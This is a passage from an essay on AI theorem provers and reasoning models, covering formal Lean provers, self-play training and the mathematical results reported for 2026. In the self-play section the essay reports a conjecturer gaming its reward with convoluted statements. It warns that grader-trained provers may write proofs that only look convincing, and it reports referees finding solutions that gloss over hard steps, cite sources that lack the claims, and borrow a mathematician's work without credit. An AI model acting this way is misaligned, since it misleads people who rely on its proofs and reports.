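The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. That nearly doubled the success rate in number theory, but AlphaProof still failed on four out of five problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Both problems it missed at the 2024 olympiad were in combinatorics. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an analysis on the blog Lemmata, found that the medium and hard problems it missed seemed to need deeper understanding and more creativity. The post raised the question of whether such systems could only grind out fairly straightforward solutions. That was too pessimistic about the field, but AlphaProof's results did vary widely by subject.

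Of all the systems that reached olympiad standard, AlphaProof best supports the mechanism predicted in 2019. Its network was tiny compared with the language models of its time, and nine tenths of its training data in the main phase came from the loop. These proportions don't show how well it would have done with only hand-formalized statements. But Mathlib and similar collections hold far fewer than 80 million statements, and most of theirs are not competition problems, so AlphaProof probably could not have practised on such a scale without translation.

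### Language models learn to write Lean

Other groups took large language models that could already reason about mathematics in words and trained them to write proofs in Lean. These provers improved quickly on two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. The best prover of early 2022 had solved about 30 percent of miniF2F. PutnamBench contains about 650 formalized problems from the Putnam, the leading university mathematics competition in North America.

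| Prover | Released | miniF2F | PutnamBench problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | February 2025 | 67.6% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | July–August 2025 | 92.7% | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 |

These are each prover's best results, and some used far more computing than others. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9 percent with 8,192 attempts per problem and 82.4 percent with 32.

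The first DeepSeek-Prover, from 2024, used the same approach as AlphaProof on a smaller scale, with translated statements and expert iteration. Rute suspected that its scores might partly reflect practice on the test problems, since the prover seemed to have tried each one repeatedly during training, but he stressed that this might be too cynical. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a much larger successor, with up to 671 billion parameters, that uses reinforcement learning to break a theorem into subgoals.

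Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, then matched DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a model 80 times smaller. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, proved 84.6 percent of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Part of its ability came from the larger model. Lin and colleagues started from Qwen3, a family of general language models, and first trained it on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written. Their own training then improved it further.

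They improved on it partly by controlling the difficulty of the problems. When the prover failed, Lean could extract the subgoals that the attempt left open, and these became new, usually easier statements to prove. A language model also wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Reinforcement learning used only problems that the prover solved in some attempts, but no more than 75 percent of them.

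Lin and colleagues also trained the prover to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages. This added about two percentage points on miniF2F. On the harder PutnamBench, it raised the number of problems proved within 32 attempts each from 43 to 57. FriendliAI's page *OProver 32B* similarly reports that a later open prover scored 4.9 to 7.4 points lower on the five benchmarks tested without feedback from Lean.

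The translator used for Goedel-Prover-V2 also improved by expert iteration, but without the prover. Claude Sonnet 4, a general language model, wrote the first 50,000 translations. In later rounds, the translator trained on its own translations that had passed a syntax check by Lean and a meaning check by a language model. Its translations eventually passed for 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for an earlier translator. Szegedy had expected the translator and prover to improve each other. Here the translator supplied the prover with problems, but a language model judged the translations in the prover's place.

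### Lemmas and long searches

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, made the largest jump on PutnamBench. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), its basic training was ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 for a failure. Training left out problems the system proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. The system generated easier variants of problems that were too hard.

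Seed-Prover's main novelty was to build proofs from separate lemmas. Earlier provers of this type wrote a theorem's whole proof as one block, and a single mistake could ruin it. Seed-Prover writes the lemmas first and then a main proof that uses them. Lean checks each lemma on its own, so after a failed attempt, the prover can reuse the lemmas it has already proved.

For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts by listing about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, a conjecture may be that the function is always increasing, or that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or refute each conjecture, and proposes more based on what it has proved. After several days, it has thousands of proven facts about the problem and selects a few hundred for the main proof. The facts that were hardest to prove were often crucial.

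ByteDance took part in the 2025 olympiad by invitation and solved four of the six problems before the deadline and a fifth after it. A separate geometry program solved one of the first four in two seconds, and Seed-Prover proved the others. Human experts had again translated the questions, and a language model had suggested the answers.

Longer search raised these scores considerably. In its lightest setting, which takes an hour or two, Seed-Prover proved 201 of the PutnamBench problems. A setting that uses more compute and works separately on difficult lemmas raised this to 331 with the same model. But this kind of search needs good lemmas, and Seed-Prover's came from a language model reasoning at length in ordinary language.

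### Aristotle and AxiomProver

Harmonic, an American company, combined nearly all of these ideas in one system. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a search in the style of AlphaZero, guided by a large language model that Harmonic trained further by expert iteration on automatically translated statements. The search can try to refute a goal as well as prove it. Training also uses the smaller theorems proved along the way, much like the hindsight replay that Szegedy recommended in 2019. Aristotle can also train on its own attempts at a single problem, as AlphaProof did.

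Aristotle differs from AlphaProof mainly in how it plans a proof. It first writes an informal proof and breaks it into short lemmas, then translates the lemmas into Lean and searches for a proof of each. If some remain unproved, it revises the list and tries again. Aristotle therefore uses autoformalization on its own informal proofs rather than on a textbook.

At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle produced formal proofs for five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. People translated the problem statements into formal language, but the system translated all of its own lemmas. It used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, roughly 70 times the size of AlphaProof's network.

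One of Aristotle's solutions shows how informal and formal reasoning work together. The problem concerned infinite sequences of whole numbers. Aristotle's informal proof was wrong because it used "decreasing" interchangeably for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at some point. While translating the proof into Lean, Aristotle kept the main ideas and repaired the error, and the formal check ensured that the result was correct.

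Harmonic also found evidence that informal reasoning helps the formal search. Early in training, the team had to force the model to write comments in ordinary language between its tactics. Later the model wrote them everywhere on its own, although the reward depended on proofs. This weakens the case for strictly separating the language model from the formal reasoner, as Szegedy's 2020 diagram does.

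In 2025, Aristotle was already going beyond competition problems. It proved several theorems missing from Mathlib and found four exercises in Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis that were false as stated. By October 2026, it had found and formally verified the first proofs of some new results in additive number theory, according to *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026). The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson studied those proofs, questioned the system about them through its chat interface, then wrote new proofs for the paper using some of Aristotle's methods.

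AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, 8 of them within the time limit for human contestants. A typical contestant solves very few Putnam problems. The result came only months after Seed-Prover proved about half of PutnamBench. Axiom published the proofs, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) cites them among other collections of machine proofs.

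AxiomProver has since worked on research problems with less human preparation than the olympiad systems had. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) is about numbers not divisible by any square greater than 1. The system received the problem in ordinary language, without the answer. It found a formula that holds in every number base, wrote the formal statement and proved it. In a similar test, described in *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), AxiomProver received three theorems without proofs and produced both the formal statements and the proofs.

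This is close to what Szegedy had in mind, since one system translates a problem and then solves it. But the human authors chose the problems and wrote both papers, explaining that a Lean file is written for a type-checker and is hard to turn into a proof that people can follow. It is also hard to tell from the tests whether AxiomProver's skill came mostly from formal training or from the language model behind it. With AlphaProof, one can at least compare the size of the network and the sources of its data.

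### Provers that invent their own problems

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) directly tests Szegedy's claim that self-play could not work in mathematics without a measure of interestingness. One language model plays two roles, a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them.

The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, together with a lemma from its proof, and writes a related statement. The prover then tries several times to prove the new statement. The conjecturer may train on it if the prover succeeds at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, and if the proof uses the lemma. The conjecturer learns from this to write problems that the prover can only just solve. As the prover improves, conjectures must be harder to pass the same test.

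A conjecture can be hard merely because it is complicated, so besides selecting for difficulty, Dong and Ma discarded the conjectures that were longest relative to their proofs. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, because the conjecturer might otherwise have settled on one kind of problem.

In Dong and Ma's main Lean experiment, STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It eventually proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13 percent for the best earlier system that used expert iteration. Some of the gain may have come from a better starting model, since STP began with a version of DeepSeek-Prover. A second experiment, in Isabelle, is a fairer test. Dong and Ma took the model at several stages of training and switched it from self-play to expert iteration, and each time continuing with self-play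 made better use of additional computing. The prover could prove at least 47 percent of the conjectures, so it always had proofs to learn from.

Self-play eventually stopped improving the prover. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran it for much longer and found that the conjecturer learned to exploit its reward by writing artificially complicated statements. These were hard enough to qualify for the reward but useless for training the prover. By the end, more than 80 percent of the conjecturer's problems had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or".

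Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, a copy of the language model that scores each new problem. A problem scores well if it is relevant to a target the prover has not yet solved and its statement is clean and natural. For one target, a theorem about the sides of a triangle, the conjecturer with the Guide proposed a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a sensible first case, while the conjecturer without it produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

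A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Guide for 200 rounds on about 3,300 problems and solved more of them than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. The small model had practiced on these problems at length, so the result doesn't show that it is a better prover in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a more informative comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimated that self-play with the Guide would eventually solve 7 percent more problems than that method.

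Szegedy was therefore wrong if he meant that self-play could not help a prover, but his condition has held up well. STP worked because its filters kept the conjectures close to problems that people had written. Longer training also needed an explicit judge of quality. The researchers used a language model trained on human mathematics, and adjusted its instructions after reading the conjecturer's output. Its judgments were a usable substitute for a general solution to the problem of interestingness, which the researchers did not find.

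None of these systems has gone from the rules of logic to advanced mathematics as AlphaZero went from the rules of chess to superhuman play. Minimo, which started from axioms alone, never got beyond elementary facts. STP and its successor started with models that had already been trained on Mathlib and much else. Researchers are only beginning to develop a theory of how far a prover can improve by training on its own proofs. Most earlier analyses of self-play dealt with opponents, but a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when their cooperation can expand the set of theorems the prover can prove.

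### Where improvement slowed

Even after translation had produced millions of problems, good ones were still hard to obtain. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of the problems that provers had failed to solve in an earlier translated collection, and more than 80 percent were mistranslations. Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 problems from the same collection and removed a third of them because a language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible. Mistranslations are harmless when a prover can quickly refute them, as AlphaProof often could, but the rest waste attempts and make a prover look weaker than it is.

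Lean's library had too little support for olympiad geometry, so ByteDance and Harmonic each built a separate program for it. ByteDance's program generated 230 million geometry problems for its model to train on. Some algebra was also difficult to formalize. A few of the miniF2F problems that were hardest for Seed-Prover are fairly easy to solve in words, but their solutions involve counting the roots of a polynomial or using the relation between its roots and coefficients, and both are tedious in Lean. A formal prover can fail on such a problem even if its underlying language model can solve it in words.

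Long proofs became less of an obstacle. DeepHOL had proved mostly short lemmas, but Seed-Prover could write proofs of more than 1,000 lines by dividing them into lemmas short enough to prove and check separately. The difficulty was then in choosing the lemmas. For DeepHOL in 2019, people had already chosen them when they built the library. In Seed-Prover and Aristotle, a language model chooses them, which is probably the largest contribution of informal reasoning to these systems.

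Combinatorics stayed hard throughout 2025. Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 past olympiad problems in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics, and it solved 30 of 100 problems on CombiBench, a combinatorics test. Such problems often define a new game or arrangement, so a library of standard concepts helps less. Aristotle failed to solve one problem from the 2025 olympiad, and no other AI system that reached gold level solved it either. Avigad counts four companies that claimed gold that summer, two with formal proofs and two with ordinary-language ones.

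## Models that reason in natural language

OpenAI and Google were the two companies that won olympiad gold in 2025 with proofs in ordinary language. Their models read the same questions as the contestants and answered in English. Nobody translated the questions into Lean, and no kernel checked the answers. Szegedy's forecast mostly ruled this out, because he assumed that a machine would have to learn to reason from formal data. Yet models that reason in natural language produced most of the famous results of 2026.

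### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, including textbooks, papers and discussions among mathematicians. In the process, it picks up definitions, standard techniques and ways of arguing. But this training alone doesn't make its reasoning reliable, since a common mistake can be as likely a continuation as the truth.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Suppose the problem x is to find the remainder when you divide 2¹⁰⁰ by 7. One round goes like this:

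1. The model writes several solutions, each with a long stretch of working before the final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, which is 2. It ignores the working and gives a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program works out the average reward r̄ for the group.
4. Training increases the sum of (r − r̄) log π(y | x) over the group, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to solution y.

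If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25. The right ones get a weight of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the difficulty of the problems matters as much as in expert iteration.

The model learns to reason without being shown how. To find the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7, for example, it might write that 2³ leaves 1, so 2⁹⁹ also leaves 1 and 2¹⁰⁰ leaves 2. Solutions that contain such a step reach the right answer more often, so training makes such steps more common, along with habits such as checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025. Its model's score on a qualifying test for the American mathematics olympiad rose from about 16 percent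 to more than 70 percent.

This method avoids the shortage that Szegedy worried about. It needs problems with answers, which textbooks and competitions supply in large numbers, and the problems can stay in words, so it doesn't matter whether Lean has a definition of a random variable. Thang Luong, who leads a mathematical reasoning team at Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that there was "only a handful of problems you can formalize" and that everything else needed natural language (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

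This reward is less reliable than a kernel's check. A blind guess at the remainder is right one time in seven, and training would then reinforce any bad reasoning that came before it. Many research problems also ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. A second language model can instead read the proof and grade it. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, worked this way. DeepSeek trained the grader on proofs that experts had scored, and used a further check to test whether the faults it identified were real. The prover, trained on the grades, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad without Lean.

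Szegedy was right that an informal proof needs an expert reader, but he missed that a language model could do the reading cheaply, though imperfectly. Because such a grader makes mistakes, a prover trained against it may learn to write proofs that only look convincing.

The grader's accuracy matters again when people use the finished model. A laboratory can let a model think for hours or run many copies at once, but something then has to pick out the correct attempts. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that the grader accepts every correct proof but also one wrong proof in a hundred. Out of ten thousand attempts, the grader will accept about 10 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones. A kernel would accept only the 10 correct ones. Searching in prose therefore works only if the model is often right or the grader is very good. Both were improving in 2025.

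OpenAI's experimental model attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contestants' time limit, without tools or internet access. It scored 35 points out of 42, and three former medallists had to agree on every mark. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation while the model was answering, rather than a method specific to the task.

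### First Proof

Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions by known techniques. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set a test closer to research, with ten questions that had come up in their own work and whose answers they had not published. Anybody could try them for a week in February 2026.

OpenAI ran a model that was still in training. It solved two of the problems at first and more as training went on, and OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed a sixth solution until other mathematicians found it wrong. People helped the model by sometimes suggesting that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, asking for clearer versions after experts had commented, passing drafts between it and ChatGPT, and choosing the best of several attempts for some problems.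 Google's Aletheia, a system of agents with its own verifier for mathematical text, solved six, by the majority verdict of the experts Google consulted. Nearly all the submitted solutions were in prose, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Castelvecchi.

In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves so that nobody could help with the proofs. Each system had 24 hours to write proofs for all ten questions. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. The table lists the systems from best to worst. A harness is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and has its answers checked and revised.

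| System | Main model | Cost for the set | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot, a harness from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus, a harness from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems. The four systems together solved seven. These scores understate what AI could do in June 2026. The organizers allowed only publicly available models, and they had first tried the questions on several of these, none of which solved any within half an hour. Technical faults also spoiled part of the Princeton run.

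The problems that took people longest were not always the hardest for the AI systems. Larry Guth had solved a geometry question in about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. A question about random processes had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

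Richard Schwartz had recently proved how short a paper strip of a given width can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band, a problem that had been open for almost 50 years. He contributed a variant to which the theorem did not directly apply. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and some reused his terms and even his labels without citing him. This took real skill, since Schwartz expected anyone who didn't know his proof to need years. But it also depended on having read the literature, which a prover trained only on formal libraries could not have done.

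The referees also noticed that the solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claim. Some people also write this way, but a prover that had learned to satisfy a fallible grader might do so too.

### From Erdős problems to the unit distance conjecture

By then, models had also begun to solve open problems. OpenAI had embarrassed itself in October 2025, when some of its researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems of Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that were already published. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. People who had tried the problem before had begun by restating it in terms of probability,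 but the model worked from the original statement and found a link to probability along the way. A collaborator later verified the proof with Math Inc's software.

The unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI refuted in May, was far better known. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 partners exactly 1 away, with 4 along its row and column and 8 at slanting positions, because 3² + 4² = 5². A large grid therefore has nearly 6n pairs. Better choices of spacing give each point more partners as n grows, but the number per point increases more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

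Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. According to OpenAI's statement of its result, which tedsanders shared in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, there is a fixed δ above zero such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The original proof does not give a value for δ.

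OpenAI had been testing a new reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company described it as a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. In both respects it differs sharply from AlphaProof.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send a point (x, y, z) to another point (f₁, f₂, f₃) whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the partial derivatives of f₁, f₂ and f₃, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never flattens space, and points that are close enough together always have different images. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere,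 then no two points have the same image, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Alpöge, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. On 19 July 2026 Alpöge published the map that Claude Fable 5 had found. It appears in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) as:

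```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Three different points have the image (−1/4, 0, 0):

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

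It remains to check that the determinant is constant. One can multiply out all the derivatives, but a change of variables is quicker. Let s = 1 + xy and t = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x is not zero, the map becomes:

```
f₁ = (s² + s − ts³)/x²
f₂ = (4s + 2 − 3ts²)/x
f₃ = tx
```

The step from (x, y, z) to (x, s, t) has determinant −x³. The step from there to (f₁, f₂, f₃) has determinant 2/x³, because every term containing s or t cancels. Their product, −2, is the determinant of the whole map where x is nonzero. This determinant is a polynomial, so it must also be −2 where x is zero.

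The new variables also show where the three points come from. f₃ is zero only if x or t is zero. If x is zero, then f₂ = y and f₁ = z + 4y², so y must be 0 and z must be −1/4, which gives the first point. If t is zero, then f₂ = 0 requires s = −1/2, so f₁ = −1/(4x²), which equals −1/4 only when x is 1 or −1.

A person can check all this on one sheet of paper, so nobody needed a proof assistant to believe the result, though somebody had verified it in Lean by the next morning. The hard part was finding the map. In a search of that kind, a model can test its own candidates by calculation, without a formal library or a grader that it could fool. Few famous problems can be settled this way. Refuting the unit distance conjecture, for example, requires a proof about infinitely many arrangements, which a table of values can't provide.

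Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the map but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians soon found part of an explanation. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of two smaller polynomials. A map with constant determinant is therefore a counterexample if one of its coordinates is such a product, as f₃ is, being x times t. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) derives the same map from a general scheme and shows that a typical point in its range is the image of exactly three points. The case of two variables is still open.

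### Ten thousand agents

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An early version of GPT-6 Astra had found the solutions for less than $2,000 each, at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

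OpenAI's next result cost thousands of times as much. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows:

```
∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p + νΔv + F,   ∇·v = 0
```

Here v is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and F any outside force. The question, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. Finite energy does not rule this out. A swirl of width w and speed v has an energy of roughly v²w³, so if it shrinks while its speed grows like 1/w, the speed has no limit but the energy falls. The problem was hard because viscosity works against such a concentration.

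On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the breakdown can happen. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite. This settles the official problem, which allows a smooth force. Aaronson notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that whether a fluid can break down without one is unresolved.

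OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It used a new model that had been training for only four days, and assigned separate groups of agents to each version of the question, some to prove it and some to disprove it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them first showed, in 50 hours, that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. Staff also used Codex, by now OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, and switched to a better version of the model when training produced one.

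The successful group of around 10,000 agents reached a proof after 88 hours, having written about 130 billion tokens, or some 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean only after this, and the translation and verification took another 17 hours. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Aaronson at $15 million or more.

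People contributed mathematical ideas as well as management. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had made it work for a fluid without viscosity, but it needed a force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge used several AI models to make the force smooth, and announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. The two had been using OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw their work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their sessions helped to improve its models.

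OpenAI's proof was as remarkable for its length, 166 pages, as for its subject. In May, Luong had said that current models could write proofs of three or four pages, that Google's internal models might soon reach ten, and that a hundred was out of reach. In July, less than seven weeks before OpenAI's proof, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because a language model tends to fill gaps with plausible padding.

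### One agent and one prompt

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, so the huge team was not essential. OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, which answers the objection Willison had made in August. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with a Lean version.

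Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result most personal to him was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does, unless fast algorithms exist for a vast class of problems that experts consider hard. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 88 percent of the maximum.

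Other results in the collection were very different. One is a method for multiplying large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which many had thought was the minimum, though the saving is far too small to matter in practice. Another answers a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The answer is the opposite of what most experts expected, so a model that only recombined its training text would be unlikely to find it.

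Hardly anybody understood the proofs when they appeared. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. The proof relied on a recursive code that she called "some alien craziness", and the paper's citations were often irrelevant. Szegedy had warned in 2019 that a prover without human texts would produce alien mathematics. This model was trained on more human mathematics than any person has read, yet it also produced alien mathematics. The main reason to believe the proof was its Lean version.

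More results of this size followed in November. Three days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the result using the determinant and the permanent, which each combine the entries of an n-by-n table into one number. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a power of n, while the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs, needs more than any power of n. A day later OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. The method behind its October release had already reached that exponent, and the new proof showed that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT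 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected such a proof to be much easier than P versus NP.

### What the laboratories have not published

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training recipe for the models behind these results. In its account of Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gives the number of agents, messages and tokens, but not the problems the model trained on or what it was rewarded for. OpenAI also doesn't say there whether the agents tested any of their lemmas in Lean during the 88 hours before the formal translation began.

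The most important unknown is whether training rewarded the models for formal proofs. A general-purpose model can still train on Lean proofs, along with mathematics, computer code and everything else. Mathematics is likely to make up a good part of the mixture because its answers are so easy to check. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes a sceptical remark that OpenAI's insistence that its olympiad model was general made the writer doubt it. In February 2026 James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that greater rigour was a primary focus in training the model the company used for First Proof, but he did not say how the company rewarded it.

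Some evidence suggests that Lean played a part. GPT-6 Astra could formalize a 166-page proof in 17 hours, and Claude wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. Models probably don't become that fluent without practice, and when they practise, Lean's kernel can check their proofs automatically and provide a reliable reward. Such practice might also make a model more careful in prose. However, DeepSeek's published systems reached olympiad level with answer-checking and a language model as grader, so formal rewards aren't necessary to reach that level. No publicly known training method has produced results comparable to those of September or October.

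Laboratories have documented the order in which their models' informal and formal proofs were produced much better than they have documented the training. In the cases they described, the model found the argument in ordinary language, and a formal version came later, if at all. Determining whether formal training made the model good enough to find the argument would require training two otherwise identical models, one with Lean rewards and one without, and publishing the comparison.

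## What formal checking contributed to the results of 2026

Formal mathematics has three uses for a machine that looks for proofs. It can supply the reward in training, which makes the model better at mathematics before anyone gives it the problem. It can guide the search by exposing false lemmas and broken steps while the model is still working. It can also check the finished proof, so that people know whether to believe it. Szegedy's forecast rested on the first two uses. He expected checking to be useful too, but he didn't expect it to make the machine superhuman. For the leading results of 2026, only the checking is well documented.

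Lean's contribution depended on how it was used. Without Lean, a model trained on rewards from its kernel would probably have been weaker, and a search that relied on its error messages would have wasted time building on false lemmas. Where Lean only checked the final proof, the model would have found the same argument without it, but people would have taken longer to trust the result.

### Erdős problem 728

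In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used two AI systems to solve problem 728 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. The problem concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a + b = n, then a!b! divides n!. Erdős asked whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by roughly a chosen multiple of log n and neither a nor b is tiny compared with n. For example, if a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10, then 5!7! = 604,800 divides 10!2!, which is 12 times as large.

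OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument in ordinary language. It sets a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, which leaves a simpler condition:

```
(m + k)!/(m! k!)  divides  (2m)!/(m! m!)
```

In the example, 21 divides 252. By a 19th-century theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides the right-hand side equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For instance, 5 is written 12 in base 3. Adding 12 to itself produces two carries, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice. The task is then to find values of m that produce many carries in every small prime base at once, and a counting argument shows that such values exist.

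The idea for this argument came from a general language model working in natural language. Aristotle, Harmonic's formal prover, then translated the argument into Lean and verified it. Aristotle had been trained on proofs that Lean accepted, so formal rewards helped produce the verifier.

Formal checking could not have detected that the first attempt proved less than Erdős seems to have intended, because the weaker version is also true. A second attempt proved the full version after people had commented on the first.

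### Claude's attempt in August

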